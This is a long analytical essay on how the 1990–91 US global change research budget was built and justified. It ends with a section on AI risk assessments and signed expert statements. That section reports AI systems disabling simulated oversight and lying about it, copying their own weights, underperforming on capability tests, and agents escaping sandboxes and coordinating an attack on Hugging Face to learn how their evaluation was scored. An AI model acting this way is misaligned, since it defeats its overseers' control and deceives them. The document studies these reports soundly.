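The January 1990 request was $1,034.1 million, an increase of $374.8 million. Robert Corell, the committee's vice chairman and head of geosciences at the NSF, told Pennisi that this increase, unlike the previous year's, was new money.

The committee's tables mostly support Corell's claim, though he had an interest in making it. If an agency had moved old programs into the focused table for 1991, its contributing total should have fallen. Six of the seven agencies asked for more money for both contributing and focused research. The EPA's contributing total fell from $83.3 million to $50.6 million, mostly in ecosystem research, while its focused budget for ecosystems doubled. Some of the EPA's increase may therefore have been relabeled money, but the agency accounted for only $12.8 million of the $374.8 million total increase.

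Congress did not grant all of the request Corell described. In early 1991 the Committee on Earth Sciences, by then renamed the Committee on Earth and Environmental Sciences, reported what Congress had enacted. The figures are again in millions of dollars.

| Agency | 1990, restated | 1991 request | 1991 enacted | Share of the requested increase enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 488.6 | 661.0 | 651.6 | 95% |
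| NSF | 55.0 | 103.0 | 87.1 | 67% |
| NOAA | 18.0 | 87.0 | 47.0 | 42% |
| Energy | 50.0 | 66.0 | 65.6 | 98% |
| Agriculture | 21.2 | 47.4 | 38.6 | 66% |
| Interior | 13.3 | 43.7 | 36.6 | 77% |
| EPA | 13.2 | 26.0 | 21.8 | 67% |
| Smithsonian | not counted | not counted | 5.4 | not applicable |
| **Total** | **659.3** | **1,034.1** | **953.7** | **77%, without the Smithsonian** |

The Smithsonian Institution had not been part of the earlier tables, so its $5.4 million is not evidence of growth. Without it, the total rose by $289.0 million, or 44 percent. This increase was $85.8 million less than the president requested but still very large for one year.

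NOAA bore almost half of the shortfall. It had asked for nearly five times its 1990 budget and received a little more than two and a half times that budget. NASA received only $9.4 million less than requested. Congress thus changed the administration's proposed balance between ground-based and space-based research. The administration wanted ground-based spending to grow by 63 percent and space-based spending by 51 percent. By the committee's later figures, they grew by about 42 and 45 percent.

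Prediction, which includes climate modeling, received only about half of its requested increase, while observations and data management ended up with more than the committee had requested. Congress may have preferred them, but the agencies may also have sorted their projects differently after the vote. The agencies seem to have re-sorted some projects, because NASA and the EPA had nothing under human interactions in the 1991 request but $18.5 million between them in the enacted budget. The agency totals are therefore more reliable than the totals by subject.

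### The Earth Observing System

The most important item in the 1991 budget was money to begin NASA's Earth Observing System, which included satellites and a large data system. In January 1990 the president asked Congress to let NASA start building it.

The Committee on Earth Sciences requested $502.6 million for all space-based research. This covered the Earth Observing System, TOPEX and a satellite for the upper atmosphere, as well as a series of smaller missions called Earth Probes, but the committee did not give the Earth Observing System's share. In the next year's report, it proposed $336.0 million for the system for 1992 and described this as an increase of $145.0 million. That implies an enacted amount of $191.0 million for 1991, or one-fifth of the whole program. About 19 percent of this, some $36 million, was for the data system.

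The $191.0 million was more than NASA's entire increase of $163.0 million, so NASA must have already been spending money on the system in 1990, or have cut other spending in 1991, or both. Without the project's 1990 figure, we cannot tell exactly how much of the $191.0 million was new. But approval to start building was a real change that committed the government to much larger sums later.

AIP (1993) reported that NASA originally expected to spend $17 billion on the system by 2000. The first year's $191.0 million was about 1 percent of that. Congress reduced the plan to $11 billion in 1991, and by May 1993 NASA had cut it again, to $8 billion. GAO's *NASA's Earth Observing System* (1995), a review by Congress's auditors, estimated that NASA would need about $33 billion from 1991 through 2022, or perhaps $27 billion if better technology reduced the cost of the later satellites. The $33 billion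 covers a longer period than the earlier figures, so it does not mean that the cuts had failed.

A joint budget table covers only two years at a time, so this commitment was hard to see in it. The government did ask the NRC's reviewers specific questions about the project, according to the National Academies. But someone who read only the table would have seen a 35 percent increase for NASA, the second smallest of any agency, and might have thought that NASA was becoming less dominant.

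The satellites also competed with cheaper work. *Global Change Research and NASA's Earth Observing System* (1993), from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a workshop that February where leading researchers and officials agreed that the program needed more measurements from aircraft and the ground to check the satellite data. These measurements would cost at most a few tens of millions of dollars a year, but they had lacked both funding and professional attention.

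NASA answered that any further cuts to the satellites would mean removing whole instruments. Both complaints could be justified, because by 1993 the system was less than half the size NASA had first planned but was still the most expensive part of the program.

### Does "$2.2 billion in 1990" include everything?

Later writers have sometimes used a much larger figure for 1990. The National Research Council wrote in 2010 that, measured in 2008 dollars, the program had $2.2 billion of federal support in 1990 but only $1.8 billion eighteen years later. It did not say which programs it had counted.

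The $2.2 billion figure cannot come from the focused program alone, because prices would have had to more than triple in eighteen years to turn $659.3 million into that amount. The committee also listed $853.8 million of contributing programs for 1990, which brings the total to $1,513.1 million. Prices would have had to rise by about 45 percent to turn that total into $2.2 billion.

The NRC very probably added the focused and contributing programs together. Prices across the whole US economy rose by a little under half between 1990 and 2008, which is consistent with that. Adjusting by consumer prices, which rose about 65 percent, would give $2.5 billion, but budget analysts usually prefer the broader measure.

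The trend depends heavily on which 1990 figure is used. On the NRC's figures, the program shrank by almost a fifth between 1990 and 2008. But the focused program of 1990 was worth just under $1 billion in 2008 dollars, and the program grew by more than 80 percent from that baseline. Each comparison is sound only if the 2008 total covers the same kinds of research as the 1990 total.

### A procedure for separating new money from relabeled money

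The same few checks work on any joint budget table:

1. **Compare the same kind of figure.** A request should be compared with a request, and an enacted budget with an enacted budget. For 1991 the difference between them was $80.4 million.
2. **Find two published totals for the same year.** If a later report gives a different total for a past year, something other than growth has changed it. For 1990 the totals were $190.5 million and $659.3 million, and a footnote gave the reason.
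3. **Measure growth from the restated total.** From 1990 to 1991 this gives $953.7 million minus $659.3 million, or $294.4 million.
4. **Remove agencies that have just joined.** Taking out the Smithsonian's $5.4 million leaves $289.0 million.
5. **Look for matching falls outside the program.** If an agency's focused research grew while its contributing research shrank, the increase is doubtful. Leaving out the EPA's increase of $8.6 million gives $280.4 million.
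6. **Allow for inflation.** At about 4 percent, the 1990 program would have needed another $26 million just to keep up with prices, which leaves about $254 million.

By this count, Congress provided between $250 million and $290 million of new money for 1991, depending on how strictly one treats the EPA and inflation. The second step removes most of the increase in the 1990 total.

The procedure can miss existing work that an agency brings in from outside both tables, such as an old soil survey under a new title. The committee labeled every project in its 1991 plan as existing, enhanced or new, but did not give the projects' costs. Checking further would mean tracing individual projects through each agency's own budget. Current totals need the same care because each agency still decides which of its spending to report as global change research, according to the Congressional Research Service.

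## Winning the White House and Congress, and judging what the reports contributed

The charter of the Committee on Earth Sciences was due to expire at the end of 1990, and no law required later presidents to keep a joint budget. In February 1990 the Senate voted 100 to 0 for a bill that would require them to, although senators disagreed sharply about whether the country should do anything about global warming besides study it.

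### From Antarctica to a unanimous vote

Ernest Hollings, the South Carolina Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, traced the bill to a 1988 trip to Antarctica. He told the Senate that he and Al Gore of Tennessee, who chaired the science subcommittee, had gone to meet government scientists and see the ozone hole (Congressional Record, 1990). When they came back, he said, they realized how many agencies were working on some part of global change. Their bill, S. 169, would require a single research plan for all of them and have the existing interagency committee oversee it.

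But Hollings's committee had taken an interest before the trip. In *Usable information for policy*, Roger Pielke Jr. (1995) lists a Senate hearing on global change research in July 1987, four months after the White House science office set up the Committee on Earth Sciences. The Senate committee held two more, in July 1988 and February 1989, and the House held one in July 1989.

The Commerce Committee approved the bill in April 1989, and Hollings said every agency involved had endorsed the plan to define their roles. The Senate did not vote on the bill for almost ten months. Hollings blamed poor coordination within Congress, and John McCain of Arizona, who managed the bill for the Republicans, also regretted the delay. On February 6, 1990, the Senate debated it for an hour, between an education bill and a literacy bill. Voteview's *Key Vote 101st Congress > Senate > Vote 317* records the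 vote. The House amended the bill on October 26 and the Senate took it up again the next day, according to the Congressional Record Index's *Climate* entry (1990). It became law on November 16.

The unanimous vote is weaker evidence of agreement about the climate than it seems. Senators were voting to coordinate research that the agencies already did and wanted to continue. The bill did not restrict emissions or provide money, so even a senator who doubted global warming could support it as a way to manage the research better.

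### How the bill changed

The final Act, which the National Research Council reprinted in 1999, differs in several ways from the version Hollings brought to the Senate floor.

| Subject | Senate committee's bill, February 1990 | Act of November 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming | Human activity "may lead to" significant warming, which could "seriously and adversely" affect farming, coasts and health | Still "may lead to", but "in conjunction with natural fluctuation", and without "seriously" |
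| Ozone | Human activity may deplete the ozone layer; a separate title says it is already deteriorating and sets up a group to find substitutes for CFCs | CFCs and similar substances are "rapidly reducing" the protection from ultraviolet light; no group on substitutes |
| Agencies' roles | Written into the law for nine agencies | Left to the research plan |
| Budgets | Estimates sent to Congress must reflect the plan | The interagency committee may comment on estimates, and the president must identify the program's items |
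| Regular assessment | None | At least every four years |
| Effect on policy | No rule about delay | The research may not preclude or delay federal action on ozone or climate |

The budget rule probably mattered most to the agencies. The committee's bill would have given the research plan some control over the budget requests that reached Congress. Under the Act, the interagency committee can give general guidance and comment on an agency's estimate, but cannot change it.

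The regular assessment was the largest new duty. It must explain the program's findings and their uncertainties, analyze effects on subjects ranging from farming to human health, and project major trends 25 to 100 years ahead. Scientific assessments had preceded the research budget, and Congress also used the research program to produce later ones.

The clause about delay suggests that some members worried that officials might use the program as an excuse to wait. The clause had little practical force because it could not make anyone propose an action.

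The Act's wording on warming is a small test of the IPCC's influence. By October 1990 the IPCC had finished its first assessment and said it was certain that human emissions would warm the Earth's surface further. Yet the Act's finding on warming was slightly weaker than the committee's. Its finding on ozone was firmer, understandably, since scientists had measured the loss and traced it to particular chemicals. Congress may have dropped the group on substitutes because the Clean Air Act amendments, which Bush signed the day before the research act, dealt with those chemicals directly.

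### What senators cited

The committee's research bill named only one scientific assessment, by NASA's Ozone Trends Panel. The drafters called the panel's findings "new and disturbing" and used them mainly to support action on ozone, arguing that CFCs should be replaced.

McCain told the Senate, without giving a source, that according to computer models, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 2 to 3°C. This is well within the range that Charney's panel had published eleven years earlier, and by 1990 so many scientists had repeated similar figures that a senator could use one without knowing where it came from. McCain added that the exact consequences were a matter of "intense debate" and that further research was critical.

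Hollings relied more on recent events, citing the record warmth of the 1980s, droughts on three continents, floods in Bangladesh and the thinning ozone layer. He conceded that some of these might have natural causes. He also praised *Our Common Future*, a 1987 report by the World Commission on Environment and Development, for proposals such as reducing energy use. He approved of how the IPCC had divided its work, but the panel had not yet published any findings for him to cite.

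On the morning of the vote, Gore put into the record a consensus statement that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had issued on February 1. By his count, more than 700 members of the National Academy of Sciences had signed it, over half the membership, including 49 Nobel laureates. The signers agreed that more research was necessary and that nobody could yet confidently predict how severe or how fast climate change would be, but wrote that "uncertainty is no excuse for complacency". They wanted immediate action to curb greenhouse gases, including stricter fuel economy standards and renewable energy on a massive scale. The only research budget they asked Congress to increase was for energy efficiency.

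Most of the signers worked in other fields. The list includes the geochemist Wallace Broecker and the oceanographer Walter Munk, who knew the subject well, but also the linguist Noam Chomsky and the economist Gerard Debreu. The appeal contains no estimate of the warming and no evidence. A senator reading it could see that many eminent people were worried, but could not check their reasoning. It also came too late to influence the request for fiscal 1991, which the president had already sent to Congress.

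On June 5, 1990, a senator placed the IPCC's scientific assessment in the Congressional Record. Its index lists the assessment next to an article headlined "Team of Scientists Sees Substantial Warming on Earth" and within a few pages of remarks on the Bush administration's policy. The senator apparently used the assessment to press the president for action, much as Gore had used the appeal.

### What each side wanted

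Pielke, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the program, lists the motives behind it in The Honest Broker's *Trump Comes for Climate Research* (2025). Scientists expected more money for their fields. OMB wanted better oversight of fast-growing climate science budgets. Democrats thought the program might prompt political action on the climate, while Republicans saw it as a substitute for action. Congress as a whole liked the idea of research that policymakers could use, and President Bush had a campaign promise to keep.

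Pielke wrote this summary thirty-five years later and has criticized the program for most of that time, so his account needs checking against what people said in 1989 and 1990.

Bush made his promise during the 1988 campaign, when he said that people who felt powerless against the greenhouse effect were forgetting "the White House effect", and that as president he intended to do something about it. On February 5, 1990, the day before the Senate vote, he spoke to a meeting of the IPCC. Gore quoted the White House press secretary's explanation that the president thought it was time for "a call for research", not "a call to arms".

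The Reagan administration had taken a similar position. In its January 1989 report, the Committee on Earth Sciences warned that responding to global changes without a strong scientific basis could be "futile and costly". GAO titled its January 1990 report on the subject "Administration Approach Cautious Pending Validation of Threat".

Gore believed that the caution came from John Sununu, the White House chief of staff. Citing news reports, he said that Sununu had rewritten Bush's speech and removed a commitment to act, against the advice of the president's science adviser and the heads of the EPA and the Department of Energy. Gore was a political opponent repeating secondhand reports, so his account is uncertain. But the press secretary's statement independently supports Pielke's main point about the White House.

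Bush's commitment to the research was still genuine. William Reilly, the head of the EPA and reportedly one of the officials who wanted Bush to go further, recalled that the president was committed to a "very substantial research budget", including major investments by NASA (quoted in Independent Media Institute, *Why Climate Change Legislation Hits a Wall in Washington, D.C.*, 2026).

Pielke's description of Republicans fits the White House better than it fits McCain. McCain wanted research to help determine what the country should do about greenhouse gases, and in 2003 he co-sponsored a bill to cap emissions. But he also warned against "throwing money at programs" faster than they could use it. Pielke's description of Democrats is easier to confirm. Gore told the Senate that the country needed more research but already knew enough to act, and Hollings compared the government to a rich man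 who speaks up for good causes and then finds he has left his wallet at home.

Some supporters of research probably wanted to avoid regulation, and others honestly thought it was too early to decide. These motives are hard to tell apart because the science really was uncertain. A few months after the vote, the IPCC concluded that it could not yet separate human influence from natural variation. The difference didn't matter for founding a program, since either motive gave a senator good reason to vote for S. 169.

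The agreement on research long outlasted the uncertainty that first supported it. In March 2001, AIP reported that Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, called the need for a strong research program the one principle on which "just about everyone can agree". A year later Nick Smith, a Republican from Michigan, told the same committee that too little was known about the climate to make policy decisions that could significantly affect the economy.

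### Drought, ozone, satellites and delay

Several things besides the assessments could explain the budget. The most popular explanation is the summer of 1988, when drought and heat struck much of North America. On June 23 James Hansen, a NASA climate modeler, told a Senate committee that he was 99 percent confident the recent warming was not a chance variation. Radford Byerly, a former chief of staff of the House science committee, testified that the hot summers of the late 1980s put the issue on the public agenda, while climate research gave people a scientific reason to think the heat was more than random variation (House Committee on Science, *New Directions for Climate Research and Technology Initiatives*, 2002).

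The dates support part of this explanation. The summer of 1988 came just before the agencies' fall requests for the first joint budget, and the Committee on Earth Sciences mentioned the drought on the first page of its report. But the drought can't explain why the committee existed, because its charter dates from March 1987. That charter already required it to draft the administration's response to a request from Congress about an International Year of the Greenhouse Effect, planned for 1991. The first budget request after the drought was also modest, with an increase of about $57 million, and the large one came a year later.

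Ozone depletion better explains the interest in Congress. It appears in Hollings's account of the bill, in the bill's findings and, alongside the drought, in the first budget report. It also showed that human emissions could damage the whole atmosphere, which made warnings about carbon dioxide easier to believe. But it cannot explain the program's priorities, because the agencies ranked climate and water first among their research topics. The government was also already regulating the chemicals that destroyed ozone, so it needed less research to decide what to do.

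NASA's plan for the Earth Observing System, which predated the joint budget, explains much of the program's size. NASA accounted for 46 percent of the increase requested for 1991, and the other six agencies accounted for the rest. NASA also needed a purpose for the satellites that a president and Congress would support, and global change research was one.

The wish to avoid emission limits fits the timing of the large request best. By 1989 other governments were discussing a climate treaty. According to Gore, Sununu had kept American delegates from supporting one at an IPCC meeting that spring, when agencies were starting work on the 1991 budget. A president who opposed emission limits but had promised to do something had good reason to offer a large research program. But the evidence for this motive is indirect. The press secretary's remark shows that the White House preferred research to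 limits, but not that it increased the research budget for that reason.

The assessments have a different timing problem, because the first joint budget came almost ten years after the Charney report. If the report had quickly led to more research money, that money would most likely have gone to the Department of Energy, which already had a carbon dioxide program. The Committee on Earth Sciences credited that program with helping to lay the foundation for the 1990 request, but put all of the department's focused research at $20.2 million for 1989, about a tenth of what Congress provided for the Earth Observing System two years later. The committee's table begins in 1989, so it does not show whether the department's spending rose or fell after the Charney report, but the department's program was still fairly small after a decade of assessments.

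This suggests that a credible estimate of serious warming was not enough by itself to produce a large research budget. The assessments may still have had some influence, since the Reagan administration had little interest in the problem for most of those years, and a finding may have no effect on spending until officials want to use it.

### In which sense the reports justified the budget

When officials cited scientific reports, they mostly cited research plans rather than estimates of warming. The first budget report names the 1986 planning studies, but its text never mentions Charney or *Changing Climate* and gives no estimate of climate sensitivity. The committee wrote that carbon dioxide had risen by 25 percent over two centuries, but that the potential for future warming was "still poorly known". Its members included S. Fred Singer of the Department of Transportation, who later became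 one of the best-known critics of warming forecasts. A report that both Singer and the EPA could accept was unlikely to rely heavily on a finding of several degrees of warming.

The planning studies, some of which agencies had sponsored, also shaped what the money bought. Their recommendations, including the satellites, were published before the requests. The influence of the climate assessments is harder to find. The agencies' interest in clouds may owe something to Charney's panel, but climate modelers had trouble with clouds every time they used their models and would probably have told the agencies anyway.

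There is no good evidence that any report determined the amount of funding. The wider effort to double the NSF's budget, NASA's satellites and Bush's need for a climate policy that did not limit emissions explain the increases better than the reports do. None of these depended on whether the best estimate of climate sensitivity was 2°C or 4°C.

The assessments probably had a less direct effect that none of these tests can measure. They made it possible for research to serve as a compromise, although the participants had their own reasons for agreeing to it. The compromise could work only if people took the risk of warming seriously and also thought important questions were still open, and Charney's panel and its successors gave them good reasons for both beliefs. If the experts had found that the warming would be negligible, a president would have gained little by offering a billion-dollar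 program to study it. Research alone would have been much harder to defend as a response if they had been able to show damage already under way, as they could for ozone.

### Good science that few people could use

The Act requires the research plan to provide "usable information on which to base policy decisions" and the interagency committee to consult potential users of the results. Pielke wrote in 1995 that the committee had failed to provide such information by 1994, and that this was one reason the Clinton administration replaced it. The Congressional Research Service describes the change as part of a larger reorganization of science and technology policy, and both reasons may have contributed. Pielke blamed the failure partly on Congress's handling of the bill and partly on habits of American science policy that went back to the Second World War.

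Byerly, who had been the main House staff member behind the National Climate Program Act of 1978, made a broader criticism in 2002. He argued that Congress and the agencies had wrongly assumed that better predictions would make decisions easier. Even if scientists could prove that doubled carbon dioxide would warm a region by exactly 3.14°C, a water manager or a farmer would still not know what to do. He compared this to Social Security, the public pension system. Everyone could predict roughly when its fund would run out, but that did not settle whether Congress should raise taxes or cut benefits.

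Byerly also complained that scientists chose the questions and then looked for someone to use the answers. He wanted users to help plan the research and an outside board, made up mostly of users, to evaluate it.

The argument about prediction goes a little too far, because a forecast can be enough to rule out some policies even though it isn't enough to choose one. An engineer designing a sea wall needs to know whether to expect 30 centimeters of extra water or a full meter, and a government deciding how fast to cut emissions needs to know whether the likely warming is 1°C or 4°C. Byerly's argument about who chose the questions was stronger, since the agencies had given research on people a low priority from the beginning.

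The House committee's staff gave an example in their briefing for the same hearing: climate researchers could predict changes in a region's average yearly rain and snow, but some water managers cared more about whether it would all fall in one season. A NOAA program did work with local users on such questions. It cost about $4 million a year, roughly 0.2 percent of the $1.7 billion that agencies were reporting for global change research.

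Pielke and his colleague Daniel Sarewitz concluded in the early 2000s that the program had mainly benefited scientists, who received more funding, and Republicans who preferred research to other climate action. They thought the research helped prolong the political deadlock. Pielke recalls that people yelled at them when they presented this view to an Academy committee on climate research.

They have fairly good evidence that scientists and opponents of regulation benefited. The claim that research prolonged the deadlock is harder to support, because it requires knowing what Congress would have done without the program. Members who opposed emission limits also had economic reasons, which a smaller research budget would not have removed.

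In 2007 Representatives Mark Udall, a Colorado Democrat, and Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican, introduced a bill to replace the program with one directed more toward state and local governments and planners, according to Hill Heat's *Reorienting the U.S. Global Change Research Program Toward a User-Driven Research Endeavor* (2007). The bill did not become law.

The National Academies' 2017 review of the program's accomplishments was much more favorable. The committee wrote in its preface that the new knowledge had "informed many decisions" by households, businesses and governments, and had made those decisions more effective and efficient. It added that scientists could now clearly see human influence in the observations, which they could not do in 1990.

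The review was not fully independent, since the committee that wrote it also advises the program, NASA paid for the work, and one of the people who checked the draft was Robert Corell, the former vice chairman of the Committee on Earth Sciences. But even the House staff who criticized the program in 2002 called it highly successful at explaining how the climate works. They credited it with much of what scientists had learned about El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that changes weather around the world. This knowledge has practical value, since the El Niño of 1982–1983 alone caused billions of dollars in losses.

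The critics and the Academies were partly judging different things. The critics asked whether a particular official could use the research to make a particular decision, and for many years the answer was usually no. The Academies counted everything that better knowledge of the climate had made possible, including international agreements. The program did well by that standard, though the preface doesn't show how many of those decisions would have been different without the program.

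### The program in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration canceled the contract that supported the program's coordination office and dismissed staff, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. In August 2022 the office had 25 contractors and only three employees on loan from agencies, so it depended heavily on that contract. Pielke pointed out that this did not cancel the agencies' research money and that the law still requires a regular assessment. The government had published only five by then, in 2000, 2009, 2014, 2017–2018 and 2023. For fiscal 2027 the administration also proposed cutting NOAA by 28 percent, NASA's science budget by 42 percent and the NSF's research by 53 percent, according to Schwing (2026) in *The President's FY27 Budget Request*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists. House appropriations bills in May 2026 would restore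 over 90 percent of NOAA's research funds and a little more than half of the proposed cut to the NSF, but would still reduce NASA's science budget by $1.25 billion.

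## What AI risk assessments and expert statements establish

The climate program drew on questions that the White House and Congress had asked the National Academy of Sciences. For AI, governments have mostly turned to international groups of experts, which published two broad assessments in 2026. But the best-known warnings are short, unsolicited statements that experts signed.

Both assessments describe dangers serious enough to study. Neither estimates how likely a catastrophe is, and the signed statements don't either.

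### A report that governments commissioned but cannot edit

In November 2023, governments at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared scientific account of the most advanced systems. The first full report came out in January 2025. The second followed on February 3, 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

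*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can do many kinds of task. It reviews their capabilities, the new risks they pose and ways to manage those risks. The first edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the new edition omits them to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

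Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report, and more than 30 people write it. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated an adviser. These advisers gave "technical feedback only", and the writers had full discretion over the text, whereas government delegates to the IPCC had to agree on its summary. The British government supplies part of the secretariat and holds the copyright.

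The 29 countries include China but not the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a commentary on the report by Equitable Futures, describes the US absence as walking away. Americans still took part as individuals, including writers from Princeton, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed the report.

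Some of the report's writers have a stake in the subject. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI systems that do not pursue goals of their own, and the report lists such systems as a promising research direction. But the report is harder to dismiss as the work of one camp because its senior advisers include both Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who thinks fears of catastrophe are exaggerated, and Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of extinction.

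### Losing control of AI systems

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for situations where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only with extreme effort or losses. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, and others find the idea implausible. Loss of control would require AI systems that can undermine human control and tend to do so, and people who deploy them where the systems have the opportunity.

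The evidence on capability comes mostly from laboratories. Models that researchers had told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. In another case, researchers had described some files as a model's own code and weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and the model copied them to new servers. But in the report's evidence, which was published before December 2025, models often lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers.

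An AI system may have a harmful tendency that nobody intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to reach a goal, to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The mistake was harmless, but it shows that an agent can behave correctly in training and still have learned the wrong goal.

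Testing for such tendencies has become harder because models increasingly recognize tests. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. A reassuring result may therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it recognized the test.

The report concluded in February that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. Events soon made this look too reassuring. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined a July attack on Hugging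 Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how their evaluation was scored.

The report had found only rudimentary forms of the relevant behavior, mostly in laboratory settings. Hundreds of agents cooperating against a real company went well beyond that. People could still stop the agents, so this was not a loss of control as the report defined it.

The report gives no probability for loss of control, and its account of the disagreement helps explain why. Experts differ about future capabilities, about how AI systems will tend to behave and about how people will deploy them. One can write the overall chance as

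P(loss of control) = P(capable) × P(inclined, if capable) × P(opportunity, if both)

Someone who gives each of the three factors a 50 percent chance gets a combined probability of 12.5 percent, while someone who gives each a 10 percent chance gets 0.1 percent. Their estimates differ fivefold on each factor but 125-fold overall. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody yet has good evidence for any of the three factors.

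### Misuse by people

The evidence on misuse is firmer because people are already misusing AI. Criminals use it for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, though Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how often this happens. Criminal and state-linked groups also use it in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues did not settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

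Its main finding on biological weapons is more tentative. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Nobody knows how far the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work would still stop an attacker.

A company's inability to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than Charney's panel had, because the panel's prediction of warming rested on tested physics. The company's test may have been inconclusive, which is still a good reason to improve it.

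### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The United Nations traces the panel to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement countries adopted in 2024. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information center in Washington. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel.

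The members serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government. Their mandate is to review existing research on non-military AI every year without prescribing policy. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, supported the work.

The July 2026 preliminary report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers a much wider range of subjects than Bengio's other report, including education, farming, children's rights and languages. The panel found that people lack reliable ways to keep highly autonomous systems under control, and that AI agents already violate instructions in some cases.

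The panel had newer evidence on cyberattacks. Mythos, a model that Anthropic kept from general release, and similar systems had found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software within weeks. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with AI's help, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

Its members also listed questions they could not answer with confidence. They thought AI was lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but did not know by how much or under what conditions this could lead to a deliberate pandemic. They were equally unsure whether rules for AI work in practice.

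The panel wrote the report in about three months, and it contains errors that suggest haste. According to the summary, more than 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The body of the report gives roughly 60 percent, for the United States only, compared with 1940. The report also calls the rise in Firefox fixes a 1,000 percent surge, but its own figures imply at least 1,300 percent. These errors don't affect the warnings, but a skeptical budget official would notice them.

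Bengio leads both assessments. The UN panel also includes two of the senior advisers to his other report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, and it repeatedly cites that report. The two assessments therefore should not be treated as independent confirmation of each other.

UN officials went further than the panel. Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to act "without delay", and his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the facts were now "independently verified", the United Nations reported. The panel had reviewed other people's studies without repeating them. Verner Suomi's foreword to the Charney report had similarly gone further than the report itself.

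### What Washington has asked the National Academies

The closest American parallel to the commissioning of the Charney report is a study of AI and biology. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had the Defense Department ask the National Academies how AI might increase biological risks. Their report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, appeared in March 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order. The committee found that AI tools could help design toxins but could not yet design a new virus from scratch.

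Six months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for working viruses that infect bacteria. Their template was a known virus, so the result did not simply disprove the Academies' finding. But it gave readers reason to reconsider any lasting reassurance they had taken from that finding.

In a law passed at the start of 2021, Congress asked the Academies for the study of jobs that became *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2024). The Academies also published a short consultation on cybersecurity in June 2026. It called for better software and faster responses to threats, as Galvin (2026) reports in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. Neither Congress nor the White House seems to have requested an Academy study of loss of control.

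### Statements that nobody requested

In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement made it hard to claim that only outsiders worried about extinction. But it proposed no action, and someone who put the risk at 1 percent could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50 percent. The signers' motives are also unclear. A company head who signed might gain from making the product sound powerful, or from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, but would also be inviting regulation of their own company.

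The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a more demanding statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Hinton and Bengio also signed this statement, alongside Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

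Many of these signers have no expertise in AI, but that matters less here because the statement is partly about what the public should accept. A bigger problem is that the statement makes a ban depend on scientific consensus but doesn't specify who would determine whether that consensus exists. An assessment body could do so, but neither of the existing ones has taken on that role.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" AI research done by AI itself, through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. These employees know about systems that nobody outside the companies has seen. Their signatures are evidence that many of them are worried, though outsiders cannot check what they know. Advocacy groups write such appeals too. On July 31 Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United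 States Congress* (2026) demanded a congressional investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

No official requested the signed statements on AI risk, so none has to deal with them. By contrast, when Frank Press asked the Academy about carbon dioxide, he chose a question the White House cared about, and his office had to deal with the answer. The table compares the AI documents with the climate assessments.

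| Document | Requester | Question | Quantity and range | Can outsiders check the method? | Authors' interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | White House science office | How much would doubled carbon dioxide warm the Earth? | Climate sensitivity: 1.5 to 4.5°C | Mostly, though some model runs were unpublished | The modelers supplied results but did not judge them |
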